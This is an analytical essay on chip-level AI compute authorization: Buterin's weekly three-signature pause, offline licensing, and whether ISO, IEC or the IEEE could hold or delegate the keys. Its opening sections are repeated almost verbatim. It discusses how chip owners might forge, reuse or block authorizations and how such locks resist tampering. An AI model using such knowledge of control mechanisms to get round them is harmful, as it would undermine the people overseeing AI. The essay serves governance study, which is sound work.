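# Standards bodies such as ISO/IEC and IEEE as holders of AI compute authorization keys

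## How chip authorization would work, and what ISO, IEC and the IEEE are

Chip authorization is a proposed way of controlling artificial intelligence through its hardware. Training and running the largest AI models takes many thousands of specialized processors, and a few companies design and manufacture nearly all of them. Those companies could build a lock into each processor that lets it run only while it keeps receiving messages signed with a secret cryptographic key. The organizations that hold the keys could then slow AI development around the world in an emergency by not signing. Several groups of researchers have worked on the lock, but they have written much less about who should hold the keys.

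Organizations that publish technical standards are candidates to hold the authorization keys. The most prominent ones in AI are ISO and IEC, which run a joint AI committee called SC 42, and the IEEE, an engineers' association. A standards body could hold a key and sign authorizations itself, appoint another organization to operate the key, or write the criteria for signing and leave the decisions to others. No published proposal appears to name ISO, IEC or the IEEE as a signer, so any case for them has to start from what the chip proposals require of a signer and what standards bodies already do.

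### Buterin's weekly signature

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, a blog post of January that year, outlined the version that most directly calls for international signers. Buterin co-founded the Ethereum blockchain and argues for speeding up defensive technology. Critics from the AI safety community had told him that this would not be enough if human-level AI was three years away and superintelligence another three, and that someone would also have to slow the dangerous work down. His preferred response was legal liability for harm. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he wrote, he would want the capability to cut the world's available compute (processing power) by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical period. This is his "soft pause", and he sketched a mechanism for it:

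1. Makers of industrial AI hardware add a trusted chip to each unit, meaning a small component whose contents the owner cannot alter. Consumer devices get no such chip.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each sign an authorization. At least one of the three must have no military affiliation.
3. The trusted chip checks for all three signatures. If it finds them, the hardware keeps running.
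4. If any signature is missing, the hardware stops.

A digital signature uses a pair of numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. Anyone with the public key can check that a message came from the holder of the private key, and nobody without the private key can feasibly forge a signature. The trusted chip therefore needs only the three public keys. Each message would also have to identify its week, since otherwise an owner could reuse an old authorization forever. Buterin doesn't mention this detail or name the three bodies.

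The signatures in Buterin's proposal would be device-independent. The signed message would name no particular chip, so a signature that unlocks one chip would unlock all of them. The hardware could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger, which would prevent signers from privately authorizing a favoured customer. Buterin wants this because he thinks militaries are the actors most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and he expects any safety law to exempt the armed forces of the government that passes it. Signatures that unlock every chip would leave little room for such exemptions. He also prefers this approach to export controls, which he thinks rest on trusting one's own side and distrusting the other.

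All three bodies must sign, so any one of them can block authorization alone. The chip checks for a valid signature, and the result is the same whether a signer voted against renewal, failed to reach a decision or lost its internet connection.

Engineers cannot remove the second consequence by sending an explicit "stop" message instead. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a chip's owner ultimately controls what information reaches it, and so could block the message. They argue that refusing to renew a permission that expires is the only reliable remote off-switch.

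Requiring all three signatures every week risks accidental shutdowns. If each body accidentally missed one week in a thousand, independently of the others, the chance that all 156 signatures needed in a year (3 × 52) would arrive is 0.999^156, or about 86 percent. The world's industrial AI hardware would then stop by accident in roughly one year out of seven. If each body missed one week in a hundred, the chance of at least one accidental stop in a year would be 79 percent. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce accidental stops to about one in 6,400 years at the one-in-a-thousand rate, but then no single body could impose a pause. Letting signers issue authorizations a month in advance would also reduce accidental stops, but it would delay any deliberate pause by up to a month. Buterin discusses neither option, and I expect any serious version of the scheme to need one of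 them.

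## How chip authorization would work, and what ISO, IEC and the IEEE are

Chip authorization is a proposed way of controlling artificial intelligence through its hardware. Training and running the largest AI models takes many thousands of specialized processors, and a few companies design and manufacture nearly all of them. Those companies could build a lock into each processor that lets it run only while it receives messages signed with a secret cryptographic key. In an emergency, the organizations that hold the keys could then slow AI development worldwide by not signing. Several groups of researchers have worked on the lock, but they have written much less about who should hold the keys.

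Organizations that publish technical standards are candidates to hold authorization keys. The most prominent ones in AI are ISO and IEC, which run a joint AI committee called SC 42, and the IEEE, an engineers' association. A standards body could hold a key and sign authorizations itself, appoint another organization to operate the key, or write the criteria for signing and leave the decisions to others. No published proposal appears to name ISO, IEC or the IEEE as a signer, so any case for them has to start from what the chip proposals require of a signer and what standards bodies already do.

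### Buterin's weekly signature

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, a blog post of January that year, outlined the version that most directly calls for international signers. Buterin co-founded the Ethereum blockchain and argues for speeding up defensive technology. Critics from the AI safety community had told him that this would not be enough if human-level AI was three years away and superintelligence another three, and that someone would also have to slow the dangerous work down. His preferred response was legal liability for harm. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he wrote, he would want the capability to cut the world's available compute (processing power) by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical period. This is his "soft pause", and he sketched a mechanism for it:

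1. Makers of industrial AI hardware add a trusted chip to each unit, meaning a small component that the owner cannot alter. Consumer devices get no such chip.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each sign an authorization. At least one of the three must have no military affiliation.
3. The trusted chip checks for all three signatures. If it finds them, the hardware keeps running.
4. If any signature is missing, the hardware stops.

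A digital signature uses a pair of numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed a message, and nobody without the private key can feasibly forge a signature. The trusted chip therefore needs only the three public keys. The message would also have to identify its week, or an owner could reuse an old authorization forever. Buterin doesn't mention this detail or name the three bodies.

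The signatures Buterin proposes would be device-independent. The signed message would name no particular chip, so a signature that unlocks one chip would unlock all of them. The hardware could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger, which would make it hard for signers to secretly authorize a favoured customer. Buterin favours this design largely because he thinks militaries are the actors most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and he expects any safety law to exempt the armed forces of the government that passes it. Signatures that unlock either every chip or none would leave little room for such exemptions.

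Because all three bodies must sign, any one of them can block all renewals by itself. A missing signature has the same effect on the chip whether the body voted against renewal, failed to reach a decision or lost its internet connection.

Silence from the signers counts as refusal because a chip's owner could block an explicit "stop" message. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains that the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the chip, and argues that refusing to renew a permission that expires is the only reliable remote off-switch.

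Requiring all three signatures every week creates a risk of accidental shutdowns. Suppose each body accidentally misses one week in a thousand, independently of the others. The hardware needs 3 × 52 = 156 signatures a year, and the chance that all of them arrive is 0.999^156, or about 86 percent, so the world's industrial AI hardware would stop by accident in roughly one year out of seven. If each body missed one week in a hundred, the chance of at least one accidental stop in a year would be 79 percent. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce accidental stops to about one in 6,400 years at the lower miss rate, but then no single body could impose a pause. Letting signers issue authorizations a month in advance would also reduce accidental stops, but it would delay any deliberate pause by up to a month. Buterin discusses neither option, and a serious version of the scheme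 would probably need one of them.

Buterin argues that the ability to pause would do developers little harm until someone used it, that random inspections could verify it, and that the nuisance of going online every week would discourage anyone from extending the lock to consumer devices. He calls the idea a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will likely run on a laptop five years later.

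### Offline licensing

Most technical work on chip locks concerns a different arrangement, offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a fixed amount of computation. Once the chip has done that much work, the licence expires, and the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains a new one.

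The system consists of a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence is a small signed file that states the budget, and the meter on the chip counts work against it. The meter could track energy, memory traffic or arithmetic operations, but one detailed proposal favours clock cycles, the basic ticks of the processor, because they are easy to count, hard to tamper with and a fair proxy for the operations that training uses. The throttle cuts performance when no valid licence is present.

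O'Gara and colleagues also consider how an owner might cheat with licences. To prevent forgery, the provider signs each licence and the chip stores the provider's public key in tamper-resistant memory. To prevent reuse, each licence carries a serial number and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used. To prevent an owner from copying one licence onto many chips, each licence names the device it is for.

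That device number is the main difference from Buterin's scheme, because it lets an authority renew one developer's licences and refuse another's. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe how this might work in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. A national regulator or treaty body would set the compute budgets. Renewals could normally be automatic, but the authority would deny them in particular cases, such as when someone moves a chip to a prohibited country. The method works even in a data centre with no outside network connection, because an operator can bring the licence in on physical media. Refusing every renewal at once would amount to a global pause, but a slower one than Buterin's, since each chip would first use up its remaining budget.

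Under the weekly scheme, a signer answers one question about the state of the world and issues one message for everybody, whereas under licensing it answers many smaller questions about particular developers and might issue licences for hundreds of thousands of chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest, for example, that an authority could license a very large training run once the developer has passed an audit. They class this as discretionary enforcement. It lets the authority respond to conduct that nothing on the chip could detect, but the authority could also use this power arbitrarily against a single company or country, which is harder to do under a rule that binds everyone equally.

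They also describe two ways to limit that power. The first is to vary the number of signatures required. A chip could need a licence from any one of several governments, from a majority of them, or from all of them. The second is to guarantee a baseline of use that no signer can take away. A chip whose licence has lapsed could still run in small clusters, or run specific workloads that authorities had approved in advance. Buterin's outline has no such baseline for industrial hardware, so its signers would have more responsibility.

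### How far the hardware has come

No one appears to have deployed a lock of this kind on AI chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari reviewed the engineering behind 20 governance mechanisms and rated each as currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D or speculative. He rated off-switches in the chip, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", which he defines as technically plausible but without working prototypes. He gave the lowest rating, speculative, to schemes that need signatures from several parties. He found no prototype of such a scheme, and says it is still an open question how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories and what to do when one does not respond. He was considering joint approval of individual training runs, which is narrower than a weekly signature for all hardware, but both raise the same questions.

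Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, has keys fused into it at manufacture, checks that its firmware is genuine when it starts, and can prove its configuration to a remote party. Nvidia built these features to protect customers who share cloud machines, and they do not protect the processor against an owner with physical access and a laboratory. Intel already sells chips with functions that stay locked until the customer buys a licence, through a product called Intel On Demand. However, Intel's customers have far less reason to attack the mechanism than a state that has just lost most of its computing power.

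The extra circuitry might take up less than 1 percent of the area of an H100, based on one design that Ansari reviews, which scatters 10,000 small security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each across a chip. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once designers add defences against electrical attacks. He also doubts that anyone can make the hardware tamper-proof against a government, and argues for a lower standard, in which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later.

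Time is a bigger problem. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a licensing system in firmware, the low-level software on existing chips, could be ready within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. For locks in the hardware itself, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began in late 2026, that would take until between 2032 and 2034. In early 2025, Buterin wrote about a world in which dangerous AI might be five years away. If he was right to plan for that, a secure lock would come too late, and the realistic options would be a weak firmware lock or none.

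None of the rules in Ansari's survey requires a chip to stop working when a permission expires. The survey covers the EU's AI Act, the US reporting rules that the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, and US export controls on chips. The AI Act and the reporting rules relied on companies' own figures for how much compute they used, and the export controls apply at the point of sale.

Ansari regards the main objection to remote disablement as political, because countries that import chips will not want a foreign government to be able to switch those chips off. Petrie and colleagues add that it is extremely difficult to find or create an entity that all major powers would trust to enforce rules between them, and they hope that open, auditable hardware can do this instead. Decisions that require judgement would still need signers, however. A standards body may be a good candidate for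 that role because its members come from rival countries.

### ISO, IEC and their AI committee

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are both based in Geneva. The IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers most other fields. Their members are national bodies, one per country, such as ANSI for the United States, SAC for China and BSI for the United Kingdom. They produce standards, which are documents that may define terms, specify a test method or list requirements for a product or an organization. Using a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Each national body has one vote when a draft goes to a formal ballot.

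ISO and IEC share a committee on information technology, called JTC 1, because the subject spans both their fields. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026) reports that 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts take part in the committee's work, with over 500 standards in development. Its members include rival countries whose participation would matter for a chip agreement. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 participating members for the May 2026 plenary in São Paulo, including China, Russia and the United States.

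JTC 1 divides its work among subcommittees. SC 27 handles information security, including signatures and key management, and SC 42 handles artificial intelligence. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), a plenary in Vladivostok resolved to set up SC 42, which first met in April 2018. SC 42 develops AI standards and gives guidance to other ISO and IEC committees that work on AI applications. ANSI runs its secretariat from Washington, and an American, Wael William Diab, is the chair until the end of 2027. But in late 2024 the conveners of its five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China.

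In December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating members of SC 42, which take part in its work and vote, and 16 observing members, which follow it. The total is probably higher now. ISO listed six published SC 42 standards then, and a June 2026 copy of its committee page listed 59 that contribute to the UN's development goals. They include a vocabulary of AI concepts (ISO/IEC 22989), guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894) and a management-system standard (ISO/IEC 42001), which sets out the policies and reviews that an organization using AI should maintain. A company can follow all three and still train a dangerous model, because they concern how organizations manage AI and don't set a point at which the world's AI hardware should stop.

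SC 42 also has official links with outside organizations, which may contribute to its work but have no vote. In June 2026, 26 organizations had links with the committee as a whole, including the OECD, UNESCO, the European Trade Union Confederation and the IEEE.

### The IEEE Standards Association

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association based in New York. Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), produces the specifications for Ethernet and Wi-Fi, and the rules that most processors follow for arithmetic with decimal fractions. It has also published a series of AI standards on ethical design, including one on the transparency of autonomous systems.

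Countries have no vote in the IEEE Standards Association. It has individual and corporate members, and only one of the two groups votes on a given project. When corporate members vote, a company does so in its own name, whereas in ISO or IEC its employees have to work through a national body. For a chip agreement, the IEEE would bring engineers who understand the hardware, but no government would have a formal seat.

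### What a signer has to do

A key holder would first have to judge whether to give its weekly signature. Buterin would trigger the pause on warning signs that near-superintelligent AI is starting to do things that risk catastrophic damage, but he does not say who would watch for the signs or how serious they would have to be. A signer would need access to incident reports from laboratories, people able to assess them, and a written test for when to withhold its signature. Under a licensing scheme, it would instead need audits of particular developers.

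The standards body then has to decide on time. Weekly signatures would mean 52 decisions a year to let AI work continue, most of them presumably routine. Formal ballots in standards bodies take much longer than a week, so the body would have to delegate the decision to a few people or a standing rule. Restarting after a pause also requires a decision, because the three-out-of-three rule doesn't end a pause after one or two years. Any one of the bodies could prolong it by continuing not to sign.

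The signer must protect the private key from thieves and from governments that might try to compel its use, and must not lose it. O'Gara and colleagues recommend storing the provider's public key in memory that nobody can modify, which protects against forgery. But if the signer then lost its private key, every locked chip would stop working permanently unless the designers had built in a replacement key.

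Finally, the signer has to answer for its decisions. If it withheld a signature, the owners of idle data centres would want to know who made the decision, on what evidence, and where they could appeal. If it signed and an accident followed that a pause would have prevented, governments would ask who had signed that week and on what evidence.

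## The case for a standards body as a signer

The published idea closest to giving a standards body an authorization key is in Judit Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*. It proposes that the European Union create a new body to license the interfaces through which customers reach high-risk AI models. The body could revoke the access keys of anyone who broke its rules. Bayer studied the IEEE as one of four models for this body, alongside the organizations that run internet domain names, nuclear inspections and world trade rules. She borrowed the IEEE's working groups for drafting policy, but classed the IEEE's enforcement as voluntary and gave the keys to the new body.

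Since no published proposal appears to make a standards body itself a signer, the case for one is a reconstruction. It is strongest for ISO and the IEC, and it runs like this:

1. ISO and the IEC are private associations. They belong neither to an army nor to a group of governments.
2. The American and Chinese national bodies sit on the same AI committee, with one vote each.
3. World trade law gives international standards a special status, and ISO and IEC standards are the usual examples.
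4. Governments and companies already rely on documents that their rivals helped to write.
5. Rival governments would therefore accept ISO or the IEC as a signer more readily than they would accept each other.

The case is also stronger because the alternatives are weak. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, also writes standards, but *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reports criticism that its loose procedures have let through politically motivated proposals. Some major American companies have left the ITU. The paper considers ISO and the IEC more promising for AI standards, partly because they are independent of governments.

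People rely widely on ISO and IEC standards, such as those that set the dimensions of shipping containers. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), the two organizations' members represent about 97 percent of the world's population, and in 2010 the two accounted for about 85 percent of international product standards.

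Trade law offers only limited support for making a standards body a signer. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. The agreement uses definitions from an ISO/IEC guide but does not list approved standards bodies. In 2000 the committee that oversees it adopted principles for developing international standards, including openness, impartiality and consensus, and the IEEE maintains that it meets them too. The obligation applies to published standards, and a signer's weekly decision on whether to authorize compute is not one, so the agreement would not require any government to respect that decision.

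### The United States and China in one committee

The history of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 supports the claim that rivals can work together there. A plenary in Vladivostok created the committee and appointed its American chair in the same resolution, and the committee first met in Beijing. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* counted 49 participating and 26 observing national bodies as of September 2025, about 15 percent more than a year earlier. More than a third were from developing countries.

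Equal votes do not give the United States and China equal influence, though. An early membership list from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 named 22 participating bodies, and 13 of them, a majority, belonged to the United States and its military allies. National bodies do not vote as alliances on a vocabulary of AI terms, but they might on whether to stop the world's AI hardware, so China would have reason to object to a simple majority rule. Membership has since grown, which has probably shifted the balance, though it is unclear by how much.

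American officials tend to worry about the opposite, that China is taking over. Using more than two decades of annual reports and institutional data, the United States Studies Centre found that China is now the most active participant across ISO and the IEC. Its leadership positions in their technical committees have grown between five and 17 times. The Chinese state has also offered companies subsidies or tax credits for sending experts or submitting proposals. Even so, the centre found no sign yet of capture. It attributes most of China's rise to economic growth, and finds that European countries hold more posts than their innovation output would predict. But counts of posts cannot show whether a national body voted as its government wished, and the centre wants ISO and the IEC to publish more about votes and proposals.

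The Chinese presence in SC 42 is large but not dominant. *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2025), published by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards work, reports that 106 Chinese experts are registered with the committee. That is about one in eight of the 800 or more experts SC 42 reports.

### What the American officers can do

Americans hold the two most visible offices in SC 42, the chair and the secretariat, which ANSI runs. ANSI also runs the secretariat of the parent committee, JTC 1. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether this would give Washington some control over the key.

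Neither the chair nor the secretariat has much power over decisions. The secretariat circulates documents, prepares meetings and runs ballots. Under the procedural rules that ISO and the IEC share, both must set aside their national positions, and the chair cannot also be a national delegate to the committee. The members decide by resolution which projects to start. At Versailles in October 2024, for example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) asked its American committee manager to open a twelve-week ballot on a proposed standard for describing machine-learning models, and supported a Chinese nominee, Wanzhong Ma, as its editor. The chair does have the significant power to judge whether the members have reached consensus, which would matter a great deal if the committee ever had to agree on a signature.

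A subcommittee has no legal existence of its own, however, so the key would belong to ISO or the IEC in Geneva. Seats on ISO's governing Council are open to all national bodies and rotate among them. If the Council's staff held the key, SC 42's secretariat, a private American organization that has to obey American courts, would not need access to it.

### Russian membership after 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested the neutrality of ISO and the IEC. On 8 March, ISO's secretary-general told members that ISO had postponed, with the Russian member's agreement, all technical meetings under Russian leadership (Mujica 2022, *Message from the ISO Secretary-General*). The IEC announced that its Russian committee had agreed to suspend the technical work it led. Neither organization expelled Russia.

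In a second letter two weeks later, Mujica (2022) wrote that ISO would remain "an open and neutral platform" and that each country or region would have to work out for itself how its sanctions affected participation. The letter passed on ANSI's advice that Americans could keep working with Russian participants as long as the process stayed open and nobody shared proprietary or controlled information. European Commission officials had informally said that attending ISO meetings with Russians was allowed.

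Other organizations went further. CEN-CENELEC (2022), the European standards organizations, suspended cooperation with the Russian and Belarusian bodies and removed those bodies' experts from their document systems. Standards Australia urged ISO and the IEC to take stronger action, as Nestor (2022) reported in *Standards Australia condemns Russian invasion of Ukraine*. The Council of CERN (2022), the European particle physics laboratory, condemned the invasion as a violation of the UN Charter on the same day as Mujica's first letter. CERN's member states could take a political position through it, whereas ISO, whose members are standards bodies, avoided taking one.

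Russia stayed in ISO and the IEC. That September it sent a delegation to ISO's General Assembly in Abu Dhabi, and the Russian Standardization Institute (2022) quoted the head of the national standards agency as saying that Russia kept full access to standards and its right to chair committees. He had an interest in saying so, but later records also show Russia taking part. A Russian committee, ТК 079, reported voting in ISO's conformity assessment committee in 2025, and JTC 1 listed Russia as a participating member for its May 2026 plenary.

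ISO and the IEC can evidently keep countries at war with each other as members, but so can the United Nations and most of its agencies, which also kept both Russia and Ukraine after 2022. ISO and the IEC did it partly by leaving the hardest questions to others. The Russian members agreed to the suspensions, and national authorities interpreted the sanctions. A key holder could not leave such questions to others, because the hardware would stop if the key holder waited for them to decide.

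### The IEEE and Huawei

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department placed Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on its Entity List, which bars companies from supplying a listed firm with American technology without a licence. By the end of the month the IEEE had told its journal editors not to use Huawei employees as peer reviewers or let them handle manuscripts. Its lawyers reasoned that a manuscript under review is not yet public, so showing one to a Huawei employee might count as an illegal transfer of technology. Huawei staff could still be members, submit papers and attend standards meetings.

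Chinese researchers objected, some resigned from editorial boards, and the China Computer Federation suspended its ties with the IEEE's communications society. On 2 June the IEEE lifted the restriction, saying the Commerce Department had clarified how the export rules applied to its publishing.

The restriction lasted only days and affected journals, not standards. It matters for a signer because the IEEE acted before any official had ordered it to, on a cautious reading of rules that its government had just applied to a new target. It had done something similar in the early 2000s, when it restricted services to members in Iran, Cuba and other countries under American embargo. That lasted until the Treasury Department ruled in 2004 that ordinary editing and peer review needed no licence. After 2019, American companies also held back in standards committees where Huawei took part because they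 were unsure what they could share. In June 2020 the Commerce Department issued a rule that let them disclose certain technology there.

In 2019 the IEEE's lawyers asked whether the information was public, and ANSI's 2022 advice about Russians depended on much the same question. Buterin's weekly signature would probably pass this test, since anyone could read it and it would unlock every chip. A licence that names one developer's chips looks much more like a service to that developer, and an American signer would probably need its government's permission to issue one to a sanctioned company.

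The evidence a signer would need is a bigger problem. Many of the incident reports from AI laboratories would be confidential or subject to export controls, so the signer could not share them with a Huawei engineer or a Russian delegate on the terms that admit both to open standards meetings. Standards bodies have been able to stay neutral because their work is open, and handling secrets would make that harder.

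### Which government could give the orders

ISO and the IEC are associations under the Swiss Civil Code, based in Geneva. The IEEE is a non-profit corporation under New York law. Each must obey the government of the country where it is registered, and that government could try to make it sign or stop it from signing.

The American president could fairly easily stop the IEEE from signing. Once he has declared a national emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him forbid American organizations to deal with foreign parties he names. The act exempts published information, and the IEEE's lawyers could argue that a public signature qualifies. A court might agree, but the chips would have no signature until it ruled.

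Forcing the IEEE to sign would be harder. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write and sign software for breaking into a dead attacker's iPhone, which would accept only software signed by Apple. Apple resisted, and the government dropped the case after it found another way in, so the courts never settled whether the state can compel an organization to produce a cryptographic signature.

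The Swiss constitution also allows the federal government to issue temporary orders to protect the country's foreign interests or security, and Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia within days of the invasion of Ukraine. ISO and the IEC do not appear to have the treaty immunity that protects UN agencies in Geneva, so a Swiss order to either is legally conceivable. It seems less likely than an American order to the IEEE, since Switzerland is not competing for the lead in AI and benefits from its reputation as a host for international bodies. The United States could also put pressure on people in Geneva. In February 2025 it sanctioned the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, a treaty body in The Hague.

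Under the three-signature rule, a government's power to block a signer is more dangerous than its power to make one sign, because blocking one signer would be enough to pause AI work worldwide, while continuing the work would take all three signatures. If ISO and the IEC were two of the three signers, a single Swiss order could stop both from signing, and much the same national bodies would be behind both keys, so a scheme should use at most one of them.

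The IEEE is a less neutral candidate than ISO and the IEC. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* calls it "not truly international" because its participants are disproportionately American. China's national body has a vote in ISO and the IEC, but China has no comparable formal place in the IEEE. In 2019 the IEEE temporarily barred Huawei employees from peer-reviewing its papers in response to US trade restrictions, and few Chinese officials would forget this if someone proposed that the IEEE hold a key to Chinese data centres.

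### Whether ISO is free of military ties

Buterin wants at least one signer with no military affiliation. ISO qualifies if this means that no armed force owns or runs the organization. Its independence is less clear when its national bodies are considered, because several of them are parts of governments.

China's national body, SAC, belongs to a market regulator under China's cabinet, the State Council. Government agencies also attend meetings of the Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 2nd Standards Week 2025* (2026). That committee's secretariat is in an institute of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which supervises the agency responsible for China's defence industry. Russia's national body answers to a ministry that oversees much of the country's arms production.

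Private standards bodies also have military connections. The US Departments of War and the Navy helped found the organization that became ANSI, and the IEEE publishes a standard for systems engineering on defence programmes.

Excluding every body with state agencies among its members would rule out almost any international organization. A more useful test is whether a defence ministry could instruct the people who sign. It could not instruct ISO's own staff in Geneva. This is less certain for a committee of national delegates, because a delegate from a state agency may have to follow instructions from a government that also commands an army. ISO therefore has a much stronger claim to be non-military if its staff sign than if its members vote.

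### Acceptability and the ability to decide

There is a serious case that rival governments would accept ISO and the IEC as signers, and a weaker one for the IEEE. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, however, takes SC 42's membership as its model of globally inclusive standard-setting and rates that model high on legitimacy but low on responsiveness and expertise. These ratings are policy researchers' judgements about writing standards, and a signer would need speed and expertise even more.

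Governments may also accept ISO largely because it has little power over them. A country that dislikes a standard can usually ignore it or write its own. If ISO could switch off a country's data centres, its government would have a strong reason to start instructing its national body, fighting over Council seats and questioning who hires the staff. The ITU already suffers from this kind of politics with much less at stake. Giving ISO a key could therefore damage the neutrality that made it a candidate.

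The larger gap is that nothing in the case shows ISO or the IEC could decide when to stop AI. Both act on proposals from their members rather than setting their own agenda, and SC 42's expertise is mostly in other matters. In the committee's 2025 plan, the working group on computational methods lists a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence) among subjects five or more years away. Buterin wanted the ability to pause because something close to superintelligence might arrive within about five years.

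Bayer gave her proposed organization two units for making quick decisions, a rapid-response body and a scientific crisis board, which could convene within hours. ISO and the IEC have no comparable units for AI emergencies, and would have to create them or appoint someone else to do the work before either could responsibly hold a key.

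## The case for an operator appointed by a standards body

ISO and the IEC already appoint outside organizations, called registration authorities, to do daily work that their committees cannot do, such as assigning the codes and numbers that many of their standards define. The ISO standard for book numbers describes the ISBN, for example, but the International ISBN Agency, a company in London, runs the system. ISO and the IEC could treat an authorization key the same way, by writing the rules and choosing an operator to hold the key and sign with it every week.

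Appointing an operator would solve some of the problems of a standards body signing directly. The operator could work every day, while a committee meets only occasionally. National delegates would never handle the key, and ISO could replace a bad operator without rewriting the standard. The operator could also be outside Switzerland, so that a single Swiss order could not block the signatures of both ISO and the IEC.

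ISO's published list of operators is varied. SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, assigns bank identifier codes. NASA runs a register for space data, and the American Bankers Association runs one for companies that issue payment cards. China's national standards body maintains a list of pesticide names. An operator can also be a company with a commercial interest in the standard, such as Apple, which maintains the file format on which MP4 video is based.

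ISO's own secretariat maintains the country codes, the most politically sensitive entry on the list. It takes the names of countries from the United Nations, so it does not have to decide what counts as a country. A key holder could avoid judging AI risk in the same way only if another body had already judged it.

### How ISO and the IEC appoint an operator

ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in *Directives, Part 1*, the rulebook for technical work that the two organizations share:

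1. The committee writing a standard decides by resolution that the standard needs an operator.
2. The committee publishes a call for candidates, with its selection criteria and the weight of each. Candidates must show in writing that they are legal entities, that they can fund and staff the work internationally, and that they can meet any liability it creates.
3. The committee evaluates the candidates and recommends one. The technical management board, which supervises the committees, then votes on the appointment.
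4. If the operator wants to charge fees, the council board must also approve. Fees may only recover costs, and ISO and the IEC contribute no money.
5. The operator signs a standard contract with the chief executive's office. ISO and the IEC will not publish a new standard until the operator has signed. If market need is high, they can publish a revised standard while they are still negotiating the contract.

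ISO and the IEC acknowledge that this gives the operator a de facto monopoly. The contract also binds their national members and committees, so a national body that objected to a missing signature would have to work through the committee rather than instruct the operator itself.

The committee then supervises the operator, mainly through an annual report on its services and any complaints from users. If something is wrong, the committee can advise the operator, audit it, revise the standard or, in severe cases, recommend ending the contract. An annual report is too slow for chip authorization, since the operator would sign 52 times between reports. A committee can ask for more reporting, but it would need something closer to live monitoring.

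Users complain to the operator. The committee may pass on complaints and help the operator to resolve them, but it must not become an appeal body, because that could make ISO or the IEC appear responsible for the service. This protects ISO and the IEC, but a company that the operator had refused would have only the operator's complaints process and the courts. If the refusal had shut down a data centre, neither would be likely to answer quickly enough.

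ISO or the IEC can replace an operator when its contract expires, or if it breaks the contract or goes bankrupt. The committee normally repeats the public selection, but it can skip this if it already knows a suitable candidate and a full selection would disrupt the service too much. It must also keep the service running during the changeover. This matters more for chips, which would stop working if their operator closed, than for book numbers, where publishers would only have to wait for new ones. The rules on registration authorities contain no emergency procedure for suspending an operator whose key a thief has copied, so the contract would have to provide one, along with a standby operator.

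The minimum selection criteria do not include independence from industry. Under the rules, an operator should be "qualified and internationally acceptable", which a committee could interpret strictly, but nothing in the criteria would exclude a chip manufacturer.

Funding would be manageable. An operator could not charge for Buterin's weekly signature, because once public it would unlock every chip, including those whose owners had not paid. It could instead charge a fee to enrol each chip. If the operator cost $20 million a year and the scheme covered five million chips, the fee would be $4 per chip per year, which is tiny compared with the price of an industrial AI processor. Under offline licensing the operator could charge for each licence, but it would then lose income whenever it refused one, so a committee would do better to set a flat fee.

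### The IEEE's address blocks

The IEEE runs its own register of MAC addresses. Every device with Ethernet or Wi-Fi has one of these numbers, which should be unique in the world. The IEEE Registration Authority sells them to manufacturers in blocks. According to IEEE's *MAC Address Block Large (MA-L)*, the largest block, of about 16 million addresses, has a one-time fee of $3,375, and the IEEE processes applications within seven business days of payment.

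The authority refuses applicants on narrow grounds. A company must have used 95 percent of a large or medium-sized block of addresses before it can get another, and the IEEE says exceptions are rare. A company that is sold can pass its block to the buyer, but only the IEEE may sell or distribute addresses. The IEEE does not publish how often it refuses an application.

The IEEE has little power over a company after selling it a block of MAC addresses. A publicly listed block needs no renewal, and only companies that keep their names off the public list pay a yearly fee. Network cards do not check with the IEEE before they work, so if the IEEE took back a company's block, the company's existing devices would keep working.

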